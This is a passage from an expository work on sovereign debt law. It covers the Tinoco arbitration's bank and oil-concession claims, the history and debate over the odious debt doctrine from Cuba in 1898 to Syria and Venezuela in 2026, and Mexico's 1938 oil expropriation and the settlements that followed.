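Costa Rica argued that Britain was estopped from bringing the claims. Estoppel prevents a party from reversing its earlier conduct when the other side has relied on it and would be harmed by the change. Britain had refused to recognize Tinoco's government while he ruled, but now insisted that it had been a government. Taft agreed that the earlier refusal was evidence against Britain's position. But the restored government had not been harmed by relying on that refusal, which may even have helped it succeed. Taft saw a case for holding states to their decisions on recognition,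 but he found no sign that states in general had accepted such a rule.

British investors' knowledge of their government's policy made no difference. Whether to help them was a matter between them and the British government, which had never warned its subjects as the American government had. An American bank in the same position would have had the same legal argument, but its government would have been unwilling to present it.

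The last objection was that the claimants should have gone to Costa Rica's own courts. The oil contract allowed the government to cancel the concession if the company sought diplomatic help in a dispute over its rights, and the bank's licence put it under Costa Rican law and courts. But the provisional government had shut the courts to the bank, and the judges who would now hear its case had been elected by the same Congress that passed the Law of Nullities. Taft added that an international tribunal, unlike a national court, is not bound by a country's constitution and statutes when they conflict with international law.

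So neither the Law of Nullities nor the restored constitution of 1871 could defeat the claims by itself. Taft instead asked whether each claim would have been valid against Tinoco's own government. Britain objected that he had no authority to consider this, but he read the arbitration treaty as covering the merits too.

### The bank's 200,000 dollars

By the summer of 1919 Tinoco was struggling to pay for the army that kept him in power. The June decree allowed the Banco Internacional, a bank under government supervision, to issue the new notes. The government had no proper forms to print them on, so it stamped some unissued 1,000-colón bonds with a treasury seal and declared them banknotes.

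On 16 July the treasury minister deposited a cheque for a million colones at the Royal Bank, which collected a thousand of these notes in payment. The bank agreed to keep them out of circulation. In return, the minister promised to replace them with ordinary notes before 15 September and to pay 10 per cent interest on whatever the government used. The next day the bank credited 200,000 dollars to the government in another account.

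The government withdrew all of it on 2 August, in two cheques for 100,000 dollars each. It recorded the first as expenses for the head of state's "approaching trip abroad". The second went to Joaquín Tinoco, whom his brother Federico had appointed minister to Italy, as four years' salary and legation expenses. The bank exchanged both cheques for drafts payable in New York, and Federico fled ten days later.

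The Royal Bank managed to pass on two of the improvised notes, and Britain claimed payment for the other 998. Their face value was 998,000 colones, or about 200,000 dollars at the rate in the government's books. Britain argued that the government had spent the deposit on public business through about twenty cheques. Taft compared the dates and amounts in the government's ledgers and concluded that the deposit, the dollar credit and the two withdrawals were one transaction, designed to get money to the Tinoco brothers. The bank had known about these ledger entries before the arbitration began but never produced further accounts of its own to explain them, and Taft held this against it.

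Taft's decision depended on how much the bank had known. One of its agents testified that by the time of the deposit, the Tinocos' departure "was known as a positive thing about to take place". Taft found that the bank knew Federico would use his share "for his personal support after he had taken refuge in a foreign country". Paying Joaquín four years in advance as a diplomat was absurd in itself, and the government he was supposed to represent was about to fall. Taft said that a bank that takes deposits and pays cheques in the ordinary way might get the benefit of the doubt. But this transaction was "full of irregularities", so the bank had to prove that it had supplied money for the government's legitimate use, and it could not.

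The bank still recovered something. The restored government had sued Joaquín's estate for his 100,000 dollars, and in December 1922 his widow settled the case with a mortgage on two properties for the full amount. Taft thought it unfair for Costa Rica to disown the loan and also keep what it had recovered from one of the men who had taken the money, so he ordered the government to give the bank the mortgage and any interest it had collected. The bank had to return the 998 notes.

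### The oil concession

The oil claim concerned a concession that Tinoco's government granted in June 1918 to John M. Amory and Son, a New York firm that Britain described as the agent of a British company. The holder could search for oil across about half the country for twelve years and exploit what it found for fifty. It would pay a royalty of 25 American cents on each ton exported or sold in the country. If the fields produced at least 1,000 tons a day, it would also supply the state railways with free fuel. In return, Article X of the contract protected it from nearly all future taxes.

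Taft held the concession invalid because of the tax protection in Article X. Under Tinoco's constitution of 1917, only the two chambers of Congress, sitting together, could approve laws on taxation, but the lower chamber had approved the contract alone. Britain cited five occasions on which that chamber had waived customs duties on machinery, but Taft did not think these waivers established a power to exempt an entire oil industry for half a century. Tinoco himself had once vetoed a tax exemption for an insurance company because only the full Congress could grant one, which also weakened Britain's case. Since the tax protection was a vital part of what the company had bought, Taft refused to strike out Article X and enforce the rest.

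Costa Rica thus won by relying on Tinoco's constitution, although it had argued that his government never legally existed. Taft probably applied Costa Rican law because, as he had said earlier, each claim had to be good against Tinoco's government. *Response by Professor Weisburd* (2008) suggests instead that he applied it only because the contract provided for it, which would make the ruling of little use elsewhere. But Taft had already said that this clause covered the interpretation of the contract and did not seem to cover whether Tinoco's government had the power to grant it. If the first reading is right, a contract with an unlawful regime can bind the state, but the other party must check that the regime followed its own rules.

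The oil company had spent at least 200,000 colones on exploration and another 300,000 on machinery and other preparations, and Taft accepted that it had acted in good faith. It still received nothing, while the bank that had helped the Tinocos get their money abroad received a mortgage for half of what it had paid out.

### What lenders could take from the award

The first half of the award was reassuring for anyone lending to a usurper. A later government could not refuse to pay just because the borrower had seized power illegally, and it could not legislate the debt away. The account that Britain submitted included payments to Tinoco's war and police department. Under that rule, if the bank had shown that its money went there, Costa Rica would presumably have had to repay the cost of forces that had fought its new president.

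Ludington and colleagues doubt that Taft meant to weaken creditors' rights. As US president from 1909 to 1913, he had encouraged American bankers to lend in Central America, and he had little reason to make them judge whether each borrower was democratic enough. Ludington and colleagues compare his treatment of the bank to the way courts "pierce the veil" of a company whose owner has used it as a front. The loan was in Costa Rica's name, but given who got the money and what the bank knew, Taft treated it as in substance a loan to the Tinocos.

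Taft had already considered a similar case while dealing with estoppel. In 1849 an American named Jarvis supplied a ship and arms for José Antonio Páez's failed uprising in Venezuela. Páez came to power years later and, as his government was collapsing in 1863, repaid Jarvis with state bonds. An arbitration commissioner rejected the claim on the bonds, and Taft agreed that if anyone owed the money, it was Páez. But Taft did not cite the case when he turned to the bank's claim, and Weisburd complains that he named no source of law for the bank's duty to show a legitimate use.

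It is unclear how far that duty goes in practice, because the Royal Bank's knowledge was so plain that Taft never had to consider a lender who only suspected that a ruler would steal the money, or one who deliberately avoided asking.

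## The odious debt doctrine, from Cuba in 1898 to Iraq in 2004

Lawyers who argue that a people need not repay a dictator's loans usually cite the United States' refusal in 1898 to let Spain pass its colonial debts on to Cuba, and Taft's later award against the Royal Bank of Canada. Alexander Sack relied on the Cuban case when he set out the doctrine of odious debt in 1927, but he did not count Taft's award as an example.

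### The Paris negotiations over Cuba's debt

Cuba's colonial government owed an estimated $325 million in 1896 and an estimated $406 million to $520 million when the Spanish-American War ended in 1898. Ludington and colleagues trace most of the debt to notes that Cuban banks issued to pay for Spain's war against Cuban rebels from 1868 to 1878 and for Spanish expeditions elsewhere in the Caribbean and in Mexico. From 1876 Spain sold bonds in Europe, supposedly to consolidate and pay down this debt, but the proceeds seem to have stayed in Spain. Spain pledged Cuban customs duties and taxes as security for the bonds and added its own guarantee.

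Spain and the United States met in Paris in the autumn of 1898 to write a peace treaty and spent the first two weeks on the Cuban debt. Spain had promised in August to "relinquish" Cuba. On the third day of talks, its delegates proposed instead to "transfer" the island to the United States, along with any debts that Spain had lawfully contracted for the service of Cuba or charged to the Cuban treasury. They argued that a sovereign's obligations are part of its sovereignty and pass with it to the new sovereign.

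The Americans replied mainly with an argument about accounting. They noted that Spain controlled the island's finances, that Cuba had no legal power to borrow, and that Spain had issued and guaranteed the bonds. Cuba had produced a large surplus until 1861 and fell into deficit only when Spain spent the island's revenues on wars. Ludington and colleagues compare Spain to a parent company that loads its own debts onto a subsidiary.

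The second argument was moral. The Americans said it was unfair to make the whole island pay for suppressing the independence movement if only a minority of Cubans had supported it, and even more unfair if most had, since they would be paying for the war against their own cause. The delegates had little sympathy for the creditors, who they said "took the obvious chances of their investment on so precarious a security" (quoted in Buchheit, Gulati and Thompson, 2007, *The Dilemma of Odious Debts*).

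Spain then offered to let arbitrators determine how much of the money had been spent on improvements in Cuba, with the United States responsible only for that part. The offer brought the two sides close to agreeing that a territory should inherit only the debts that had served it. The American delegates privately asked President William McKinley whether they could encourage the Cubans to accept debts for "existing public improvements of a pacific nature". McKinley told them the United States would not take on any Cuban debt in any circumstances, or encourage Cuba to accept any.

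The treaty of December 1898 did not mention the debt. Spain ceded the Philippines to the United States for 20 million dollars but relinquished Cuba without ceding it to anyone, so the Americans could say that they had never become Spain's successor in Cuba. The Cubans had no delegates at the negotiations in Paris. When Spain asked independent Cuba to contribute in 1909, Cuba refused, arguing that the treaty had ended any duty to pay.

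Spain had guaranteed the bonds, so it still owed the bondholders, who were mostly French and British. Probe International, which campaigns for the doctrine, says in *The Doctrine of Odious Debts* that they never collected in full. But in Paris the two governments had argued about which of them should pay, and nobody had declared the bonds void.

Mexico had gone further three decades earlier, when President Benito Juárez refused to repay loans that the emperor Maximilian had raised in Europe partly to pay for the French troops who kept him in power. Republican forces had captured and shot Maximilian in 1867. The case is a poor guide to other fallen regimes because Juárez had governed part of the country throughout Maximilian's reign. Maximilian might well have failed Taft's test of effective control, which depended on whether any rival claimed to govern.

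### Sack's conditions

In the passage that Howse translates, Sack calls a debt odious for the population of the whole state if a despot borrows to strengthen his rule or suppress people fighting it, and the state does not need the money. He reasons that a state's debts are lawful only if the government borrows and spends the money for the state's needs. Otherwise the regime owes the debt personally, and it ends when the regime falls. Creditors can still recover any part of the loan that brought the nation real advantages.

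Sack did not want new governments to decide for themselves which debts to disown. He proposed that an international tribunal should hear each case, with the burden of proof moving from one side to the other:

1. The new government must prove that its predecessor borrowed for an odious purpose, clearly against the interests of the people in all or part of the old state's territory. It must also prove that the creditors knew of this purpose when they paid out the loan.
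2. If it succeeds, the creditors must prove that the money in fact went to general or particular needs of the state that were not odious.

Suppose a dictator borrows 100 million dollars to buy weapons against a rebellion, and the bank knows what the money is for. The new government can probably prove its case from the loan papers. But if the bank shows that the dictator spent 30 million of the loan on a hospital, the state still owes that amount.

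Scholars disagree about whether a despot must have contracted a debt for it to be odious. Sack's definition mentions despotism, but his list of what the new government must prove does not. On Buchheit and colleagues' reading, a debt is odious only if a despot contracted it, the state as a whole did not benefit and the lender knew both facts. They define a despot as someone who borrows without the population's consent. La Vie des idées, a French online review, treats the despotism requirement as the traditional reading and contrasts it with a newer view that Sack cared mainly about the misuse of the money and the creditors' complicity. The list fits the newer view better, since Sack is unlikely to have left an essential condition off it. If that view is right, an elected government can also incur odious debts.

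A similar dispute concerns whether a revolution is enough for the doctrine to apply, or whether the state itself has to change. *A Convenient Untruth*, by Ludington and Gulati, notes that Sack distinguished sharply between political transformations, which leave debts as they were, and territorial changes, which may allow successors to divide or cancel them. In a later exchange on the law blog Opinio Juris, also titled *A Convenient Untruth* (2008), they conclude that the doctrine would therefore help almost none of today's indebted countries. Yet Sack also wrote of a nation that "succeeds in getting rid of the Government" that borrowed, which sounds much more like a revolution than a territorial change.

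### Whether the precedents support the doctrine

No treaty contains Sack's doctrine. Mohammed Bedjaoui, the International Law Commission's rapporteur, drafted a definition of odious debt for what became the 1983 convention. It covered debts incurred against the major interests of the successor state or the transferred territory, and debts incurred for purposes that violated international law. The convention's final text does not include it. A court would therefore have to find the doctrine in customary law, which consists of what states regularly do out of a sense of legal obligation. The writings of eminent jurists are secondary evidence of it.

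That is why scholars came to argue about Sack's career. Campaigners and Howse describe him as a former tsarist minister. Ludington and Gulati found that he was never a minister, and that he invented the doctrine rather than summarizing existing state practice. Patricia Adams, whose book helped revive the doctrine, agreed to discuss their findings in its online version. But in *Alexander Sack and Odious Debts* (Opinio Juris, 2008), she objected to the insinuation that campaigners had deliberately exaggerated his eminence. Sack's job in 1917 seems much less important than whether states have behaved as he described.

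Ludington and colleagues find that the Cuban and Costa Rican cases support two of the conditions, the lack of benefit and the creditor's knowledge, but not despotism. The Americans in Paris complained that Cubans had not consented to the loans, but they never denied that Spain, as Cuba's sovereign, had the right to borrow on its behalf. Taft held that Tinoco could bind Costa Rica regardless of how he had come to power. Ludington and colleagues also quote two scholars who saw the Cuban outcome as a victor dictating terms. McKinley's refusal even to examine the debts supports that view.

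Other repudiations followed looser rules than Sack's. In 1868 the Fourteenth Amendment to the US constitution voided all debts incurred to help the Southern rebellion, whether or not the borrowers were despots. In 1900 Britain agreed to take on the pre-war debts of the Boer republics in South Africa, but not what they had borrowed to fight Britain. Buchheit and colleagues explain such cases by the lender's expectations, since anyone who lends to one side during a war is betting on the outcome and has little ground for complaint if that side loses.

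Governments with no moral standing can also make moral arguments against old debts. After Germany annexed Austria in 1938, the Nazi government refused to honour loans that the League of Nations had arranged for Austria. It argued that the lenders' requirement that Austria stay independent had been against the interests of the Austrian people. It nevertheless reached settlements with several European creditor countries.

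Howse accepts that governments rarely rely on all of Sack's conditions, but he does not think this refutes the doctrine. Diplomats settling a dispute mention whichever objection fits it best. Howse regards odious debt as a group of familiar limits on contracts, such as fraud, duress and a lender's knowledge that an agent is betraying his principal. A new government might also pay part of a debt it could lawfully refuse in order to protect its credit, so partial payment does not prove that it had no right to refuse. These are fair points, but they make the doctrine hard to test, because almost any settlement is consistent with it.

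Buchheit and colleagues prefer defences that already exist in national law. Under agency law, for example, a bank that knows an agent is borrowing for himself generally can't collect from the principal, and a ruler is in a sense the state's agent. The new government would still need evidence of what happened to the money, which a fleeing dictator is unlikely to leave behind. It might also face the objection that the state took part in the wrongdoing.

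A 2024 proposal would make the doctrine less drastic. National parliaments would write Sack's conditions into law, and courts would then order a state to repay only the part of an odious loan that benefited its population. The proposal builds on the observation that the creditor side got something in both classic cases, since Spain received 20 million dollars and the Royal Bank received a mortgage. Its model is a 2010 British statute that limits what creditors can recover in British courts from heavily indebted poor countries.

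Under this rule, spending on secret police would count as no benefit, while spending on schools or roads would normally count in full. A dictatorship's more neutral purchases would count at their current value. If a dictator borrowed 100 million dollars for a ministry building that would now sell for 60 million, the state would repay 60 million.

The historical part of this argument is weak. The United States paid the 20 million dollars for the Philippines, which was less than a twentieth of the Cuban debt. The rule is more appealing, but governments mix borrowed money with taxes, so it is often impossible to tell which loan paid for the roads and which for the police.

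### Iraq after Saddam Hussein

The doctrine was fairly obscure until 2003, when an American-led invasion overthrew Saddam Hussein. PBS (2004) reported that the International Monetary Fund put Iraq's debt at about $120.2 billion, including about $40 billion owed to the 19 governments in the Paris Club. Iraq owed most of the rest to Arab Gulf states and commercial creditors.

Paul Wolfowitz, the US deputy defense secretary, told senators that much of the borrowed money had gone on weapons, palaces and "instruments of oppression". The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, and the charity Oxfam both argued that Iraqis should not have to repay many of Saddam's loans. According to Ludington and Gulati, Washington also had a more practical motive. American officials were counting on Iraq's oil revenue to help pay for the war, and they did not want Saddam's creditors to seize it through American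 courts.

By Sack's criteria, Iraq had a reasonable case for repudiating at least the loans that had paid for repression and aggressive war. But it would have had to argue the case loan by loan, and some of the credit had bought food and other ordinary imports. Creditor governments also had reason to prefer a settlement that set no precedent, because campaigners openly hoped to use the Iraqi case to help other poor debtors. Above all, Iraq needed new money. The Congressional Research Service (2004) warned that a sovereign Iraqi government would struggle to borrow from anyone until it had resolved the existing claims. Repudiation could have kept those claims in dispute for decades, as it did in Russia.

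So Iraq negotiated with its creditor governments, which agreed on 21 November 2004 to cancel 80 per cent of what it owed them, according to the Paris Club (2004). This would reduce the debt from 38.9 billion dollars to less than 7.8 billion, according to the White House's *Global Message* (2004). The creditors cancelled 30 per cent immediately and another 30 per cent in December 2005. The last 20 per cent depended on Iraq completing a three-year International Monetary Fund programme by the end of 2008, which the Paris Club later confirmed it had done.

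The day after the agreement, the head of the Iraqi National Assembly's finance committee recommended that the assembly declare the debts odious. It later did so, but the government kept to the deal. Commercial creditors settled on comparable terms in 2005 and 2006. Those with small claims received about 10 cents in cash for each dollar owed, and those with large claims exchanged each dollar for 20 cents of new bonds due in 2028.

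On Howse's account, the doctrine could have influenced these talks without anyone ruling on it. It may have helped a little, but Iraq had bigger advantages. The United States was pressing the other creditors to be generous, and a UN Security Council resolution had protected Iraq's oil from seizure since May 2003. A country with an equally brutal former ruler but no backer like the United States could hardly expect the same terms.

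Ecuador was more confrontational. In December 2008 President Rafael Correa stopped paying bonds worth about 3.2 billion dollars, although the government could afford the interest, after a commission he had set up judged the debts illegitimate. No regime had just fallen, and the commission objected to how earlier governments had issued and exchanged the bonds. The price of the bonds collapsed, and in 2009 Ecuador bought back about 91 per cent of them at 35 cents on the dollar. Correa never had to prove his accusation in court. The episode is better evidence that a debtor with cash can buy back its bonds cheaply from frightened bondholders than that it has any legal right to refuse payment.

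### Declaring regimes odious before they borrow

Sack's tribunal would examine a loan after the regime that took it out had fallen. In 2006 the economists Seema Jayachandran and Michael Kremer proposed judging the regime in advance. An international body would declare a regime odious, and later governments would not have to repay loans made to it after that date, though earlier loans would remain valid.

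The proposal builds on the theory that states repay in order to borrow again. Normally, a new government that refuses to pay a dictator's debts risks losing lenders' trust. After an announcement, everyone would expect the refusal, so it would not damage the government's reputation. Banks would foresee this and stop lending to the dictator. Jayachandran and Kremer argue that such a sanction would largely enforce itself, whereas each country can gain by violating a trade embargo.

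The formula used earlier to price sovereign loans gives an idea of the effect. If the safe return is 5 per cent and a regime has a 30 per cent chance of falling before its loan is due, lenders would need interest of 50 per cent to break even. Even that assumes the dictator will repay if he survives, and he would have less reason to do so once he could no longer expect cheap loans.

Jayachandran and Kremer also favoured acting in advance because judges reviewing an old loan may be tempted to call legitimate debts odious. By then the money has gone, and the new government is often poor and deserving. Lenders would then charge decent governments more too, or refuse to lend to them. Buchheit and colleagues likewise warn that a vague doctrine could significantly reduce lending to states in general. Even a 10 per cent chance that a tribunal would cancel an honest government's loan would more than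 triple the interest lenders needed, and many poor countries could not pay that.

Howse replies that financial markets have developed alongside contract law for centuries, even though judges apply its general standards case by case. This is somewhat reassuring, but a ruling on fraud usually affects one contract, while a finding that a former government was despotic could cast doubt on everything it borrowed.

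Advance labelling would remove much of this uncertainty, but Buchheit and colleagues doubt that anyone can agree on who should do it and by what criteria. Ludington and colleagues point to Tinoco, whose successor's democratic credentials were not much better than his own. Powerful states would presumably protect their allies from the label. A ban on enforceable loans would also stop some useful projects in countries whose people already live under a bad government. And it might do little to deter a foreign government that lends to keep an ally in power and cares less about repayment.

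### Syria and Venezuela in 2026

Iran was that kind of lender to Syria. Like Russia, it supported Bashar al-Assad through the civil war until his government collapsed in December 2024. On 2 December 2026 the new government's finance minister, Mohammed Yisr Barnieh, told parliament that Assad's debts to the two countries were "odious debts" and that Syria would pay them nothing. The Jerusalem Post's *Syria refuses to pay back Assad-era debts to Russia, Iran* reports that at the end of 2024 Syria had almost $17 billion in arrears to Iran and owed Russia about $1.2 billion, citing World Bank figures based on Syrian central bank data. Iran reportedly wanted as much as $50 billion.

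Syria's total external debt was about 22.3 billion dollars, so the repudiation covers roughly four fifths of it. Barnieh treated other creditors differently. He said Syria was close to a settlement with the Islamic Development Bank, under which it would repay 20 per cent of its debt and convert the rest into an interest-free loan over 15 years.

Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, rejected the refusal the next day, according to Iranian state television in Press TV's *Syria’s debts to Iran 'remain outstanding until paid'* (2026). On 7 December a foreign ministry spokesman, Esmail Baghaei, restated the rule of continuity, saying that Syria is still Syria whoever governs it. He added that the debts were help for the Syrian people in their hardest times, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *叙利亚新政权打算不还旧政府欠款，伊朗回应* (2026). Iran's own revolutionary government once took the opposite position.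 Ludington and Gulati note that it regarded the shah's debts for weapons as odious.

Syria has a better case under Sack's conditions than most governments that might invoke them. Assad was fighting a large part of his own population, and Iran, which sent forces to help him, can't claim it didn't know. Iran's best answer would be to prove that some of its credit paid for fuel and other supplies that civilians needed.

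By 7 December the dispute had produced only public statements. The Syrian finance ministry also said the debts were a political question for the foreign ministry, according to the Russian news agency ПРАЙМ's *Минфин Сирии не планирует платить по долгам перед Россией и Ираном* (2026). That may leave room to negotiate, as the Soviet government's early hints to its creditors did.

Venezuela has so far followed Iraq's example. After the fall of President Nicolás Maduro, it began preparing to restructure roughly $240 billion of debt, which would be the largest sovereign debt restructuring in history (Ruiz, 2026, *Venezuela Puts Its Hidden Debt Near $240 Billion*). Iraq owed about half as much. By October, an organized group of creditors held $22 billion in claims (La República, 2026, *El bloque de acreedores de Venezuela crece hasta alcanzar los US$22.000 millones*). China's loans, which Venezuela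 was repaying in oil, may be harder to settle because the United States controls Venezuela's oil revenue and is leading the restructuring. *In Venezuela, China's oil-for-loan deals run into huge US-led debt restructuring* (Ji, 2026) describes the risk of a stand-off between China and the United States.

In the Spanish opinion article *Rubio y Bessent ante la deuda venezolana*, García-Contreras (2026) argues that Venezuela should remember that Iraq got its debt relief by persuading creditors to accept losses, not by declaring the debt illegitimate. This is probably good advice for a government that hopes to sell bonds again to the same kinds of investors. Syria can be blunter with Iran because it is looking elsewhere for money.

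## Mexico's expropriation of foreign oil companies, 1938

On 18 March 1938 President Lázaro Cárdenas seized the property of seventeen foreign-owned oil companies in Mexico. He had been in office since 1934, under a constitution adopted in 1917, so the seizure did not follow a change of regime. He also took private property rather than cancelling a state debt. Mexico accepted that it owed the companies compensation, and the dispute was over how much, how soon and who would decide. The companies had promised some landowners and investors a share of their oil, and it was 1976 before an American court ruled on how the seizure affected those promises.

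### Article 27 and the understandings of the 1920s

Until 1917, whoever owned land in Mexico also owned any oil beneath it. Foreign companies bought or leased land on that basis, and some of their contracts promised the landowner a royalty, a share of the oil produced or of its value. Article 27 of the 1917 constitution, a product of the revolution that had begun in 1910, gave the oil in the ground to the nation. From then on, companies needed a government concession to extract it.

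The United States and other governments protested, and Mexico's Supreme Court partly met their objections. In five cases it held that Article 27 did not apply retroactively to anyone who had done "some positive" act before May 1917 to show that they meant to exploit the oil. Such acts included drilling, leasing land for oil, and paying more for land than the surface alone was worth. The rulings did not protect landowners who had taken no such action.

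American and Mexican commissioners discussed the matter in Mexico City in 1923, at the Bucareli Conferences. The outcome later became an issue in *D'Angelo v. Petroleos Mexicanos* (U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware, 1976), which quotes the minutes. The Mexican commissioners said their government would follow its Supreme Court's rulings and grant drilling permits to the protected owners, whose rights lawyers in the case called "confirmatory concessions". But the Mexican commissioners added that the policy "is not intended to constitute an obligation for an unlimited time". The Americans reserved whatever rights their citizens had under international law to the oil beneath land they had owned before 1917.

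Mexico's new bills on land and petroleum brought more American protests in November 1925. The U.S. Congress' *Rights of American Citizens in Oil Lands in Mexico* reprints these protests. In 1928 President Plutarco Elías Calles and the American ambassador, Dwight Morrow, reached another understanding. It reaffirmed the companies' rights in the areas they had worked before 1917, according to the U.S. State Department's *Mexican Expropriation of Foreign Oil, 1938*.

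These understandings let companies keep extracting oil from certain land. They did not rule out expropriation, and they left open whether a company with a confirmatory concession still owned the oil or only had permission to pump it.

### From a wage dispute to the decree

By the 1930s most of the American companies in Mexico had little to lose. Salt water was seeping into the old fields, and output fell every year from 1921 to 1933, according to *The Empire Struck Back*, an economic history of the expropriation. The exception was Poza Rica, a promising new field controlled by the Mexican Eagle Oil Company, a subsidiary of the Anglo-Dutch group Royal Dutch Shell. Mexican Eagle produced over 60 per cent of the country's oil, and American companies about 30 per cent.

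In November 1936 the oil workers' union demanded higher pay, longer holidays, health insurance and control over hiring for all but 110 posts in the industry. Cárdenas appointed a commission, which reported in August 1937 that the companies could afford an extra $7.3 million a year. The federal labour board awarded the workers that amount in December, and the Supreme Court upheld the award in early March 1938.

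The two sides were fairly close on the amount. The companies had offered $6.5 million if they could keep control over staffing, which the union expected them to use for large layoffs. They disagreed much more about what the companies earned. The companies reported profits of $3.7 million for 1936, while the government put the figure at $15.4 million and accused them of transfer pricing, or shifting profits abroad by selling cheaply to affiliates. The award was nearly half the government's figure and about twice the companies' figure.

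*The Empire Struck Back* suggests that Standard Oil of New Jersey, the largest of the American companies, resisted partly to show unions and governments elsewhere that it would not give in. It had more valuable fields in Venezuela, and Bolivia had nationalized the company's concessions only a year earlier.

On 15 March the companies told the labour board they could not comply. The board suspended all labour contracts, and workers began to seize loading terminals and shut down pipelines. On 18 March Cárdenas announced the expropriation, saying he had to prevent a paralysis of transport and industry. His decree, issued under a 1936 expropriation law, took the companies' machinery, refineries, pipelines, ships and all their other property. It did not mention the oil in the ground or the royalties the companies owed.

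### Hull's formula and Mexico's reply

In April 1938 Britain called the expropriation "inherently unjustified" and asked Mexico to return Mexican Eagle's properties, according to Hansard (1938), the record of the British parliament. Cárdenas replied that Britain had no right to intervene for a company incorporated in Mexico, according to the newspaper report *MEXICO FIRM*. Mexico also broke off diplomatic relations with Britain.

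The United States accepted that Mexico could expropriate foreign property if it paid. Secretary of State Cordell Hull set out the conditions in a separate dispute over farmland, which Mexico had been taking from American and other owners since 1915. His note of 21 July, the U.S. State Department's *The Secretary of State to the Mexican Ambassador (Castillo Nájera)* (1938), called for "adequate, effective and prompt compensation". Lawyers still call this the Hull formula and usually take it to mean full value, in money the owner can use, without long delay.

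"The taking of property without compensation is not expropriation," Hull wrote. "It is confiscation." He held that a stated intention to pay some day made no difference, mainly because a government that could pay whenever its finances allowed could take far more than it would ever be able to pay for.

Eduardo Hay, the Mexican foreign secretary, replied in August that no principle of international law required immediate payment, "nor even deferred compensation, for expropriations of a general and impersonal character", TIME magazine reported. He meant broad social reforms such as land redistribution. Hay contrasted the uplift of a whole people with the financial interests of a few individuals. Hull had already conceded that a government could treat its own citizens this way, so the remaining dispute was whether foreigners were entitled to better treatment than Mexicans who lost land under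 the same programme.

Hay's argument suits land reform better than the oil decree, which named seventeen companies and was hardly impersonal, and Mexico did not press the argument for oil. In a memorandum of March 1940, Mexico said that the two governments agreed on its right to expropriate "by payment of a just compensation". Hull rejected even this in his April reply, *The Secretary of State to the Mexican Ambassador (Castillo Nájera)* (1940), which has the same title as the earlier note. He insisted that the legality of a seizure depended on actual payment, and pointed out that after two years the companies had not received "one cent". Hull proposed arbitration, but according to TIME's *MEXICO* (1940), Hay refused in May, calling the matter domestic.

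Governments kept disputing the formula for decades. In the 1970s, 86 of them supported a United Nations resolution that let the expropriating state decide how much compensation to pay, as Norton notes in *A Law of the Future or A Law of the Past?*.

### Whether oil in the ground counted

The largest sums in dispute were for oil still underground. Standard Oil's *The Reply to Mexico* complained that the Mexican government denied owing anything for it. The government interpreted Article 27 to mean that the nation already owned this oil, so it had to pay only for what the companies had built or bought.

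Suppose a government seizes an oil field where a company has wells and pipelines worth $10 million and would have earned $5 million a year for twenty years. If compensation covers only the equipment, the government owes $10 million. If it is based on the lost income instead, the government owes about $62 million, with future income discounted at 5 per cent a year.

Mexico's position was too simple because, even if the nation owned the oil, the government had confirmed the companies' right to extract it, and such a right can be worth a lot of money. But a company that holds only a concession cannot fairly value the field as if it owned the oil. Washington did not fully support the companies' valuation either. According to TIME, its formula for compensation in April 1938 was what the owners had originally paid for the properties and their development, less depreciation.

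### The settlements

The companies refused to market the seized oil and tried to stop others from buying it. Mexican exports fell by half, and Nazi Germany became the main customer. The companies got little help from the courts. An American judge dismissed a suit over $1.7 million worth of oil that Mexican Eagle claimed, and a French appeal court ordered the company to pay damages to distributors whose oil it had held up.

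It is less clear how much pressure Washington applied. Silver provided 24 per cent of the Mexican government's revenue in 1936, twice as much as oil taxes. *The Empire Struck Back* treats Hull's move to suspend American silver purchases after the expropriation as an effective sanction. But according to the State Department's history, Treasury opposition forced him to back down, and in August 1938 TIME reported that continued American purchases were largely keeping the Mexican government solvent. The threat of losing the silver trade may have mattered more than any actual loss.

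Harry Sinclair, whose company was among the owners of the seventeen companies, broke with the other owners in 1940 by settling separately with Mexico. He gave up all claims in return for $8 million to $9 million in cash and at least 20 million barrels of oil at a discount. The historian Naoki Kamimura notes that the deal suited Mexico's principles, since Sinclair accepted instalments and payment partly in oil, and the agreement did not expressly cover the subsoil. Sinclair also seems to have done well. The discount of 25 cents a barrel was worth $5 million on 20 million barrels, which brought his total to at least $13 million. Standard later received an award of $18.4 million, although the government estimated that its main Mexican company had earned about three times as much as Sinclair's in 1936.

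The Second World War made the U.S. government keen to settle the remaining claims. The State Department's *Suggested Plan for Settling the Mexican Claims and Petroleum Expropriation Through Agreement* called for a joint valuation and a $9 million deposit from Mexico, along with U.S. silver purchases and credit for roads. In a July 1941 memorandum, the Mexican Embassy refused to let an umpire settle disagreements between the experts. It also said Mexico would make the deposit only when it knew exactly what "economic and financial advantages" it could count on.

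The two governments reached a deal that November. The United States agreed to buy 6 million ounces of silver a month and opened a $30 million credit for highways, according to Press' *UNITED STATES AND MEXICO* (1941). In April 1942 the two governments' experts, Morris Cooke of the United States and Manuel Zevada of Mexico, valued the remaining American properties at $23,995,991, so the compensation was smaller than the highway credit. TIME's report on the award compared this valuation with what each side had said the properties were worth, and the first two figures in the table come from that comparison.

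| Valuation or settlement | Amount |
|---|---|
| American companies' own valuation | About $190 million |
| Cárdenas's valuation of the same properties | A little over $8 million |
| Sinclair deal, 1940 | $8–9 million in cash, plus discounted oil |
| Cooke–Zevada award, 1942 | $23,995,991, or about $29.1 million with interest |
| British settlement, 1947 | $81.5 million, or about $130 million with interest |

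Britain took longer to settle. The UK Foreign Office's *Agreement between His Majesty's Government in the United Kingdom and the Government of Mexico* (1946) required the experts to value the properties as they stood when Mexico took them, ignoring "considerations of a technical character" and proceeding on "a basis of justice and equity". It also barred either government from using it as a precedent. These terms let the two governments agree on a sum without saying whether any of it was for the subsoil. Mexico also wanted to settle because it sought American loans to expand production, and Washington was withholding new credit until Mexico dealt with the British claims. Mexico paid the British in annual instalments from 1948 to 1962.

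### Whether the companies got full value

At the time, the American oil companies thought they had lost badly. TIME declared Mexico the winner "hands down" and reported that the award apparently put no value on subsoil rights. The companies also remained liable for private claims pending in Mexican courts, which might include the disputed wages. The historian Lorenzo Meyer, quoted in *The Empire Struck Back*, similarly concluded that the British settlement covered only a third of the total property value and finally put Article 27 into effect.

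*The Empire Struck Back* instead argues that Mexico paid the companies more than their properties were worth. It compares the payments with what investors had been willing to pay for the companies before the seizure. Because the payments came years later, the paper adjusts them for inflation and discounts them to 1938 at 3.2 per cent a year, the rate on a 1943 American government loan to Mexico.

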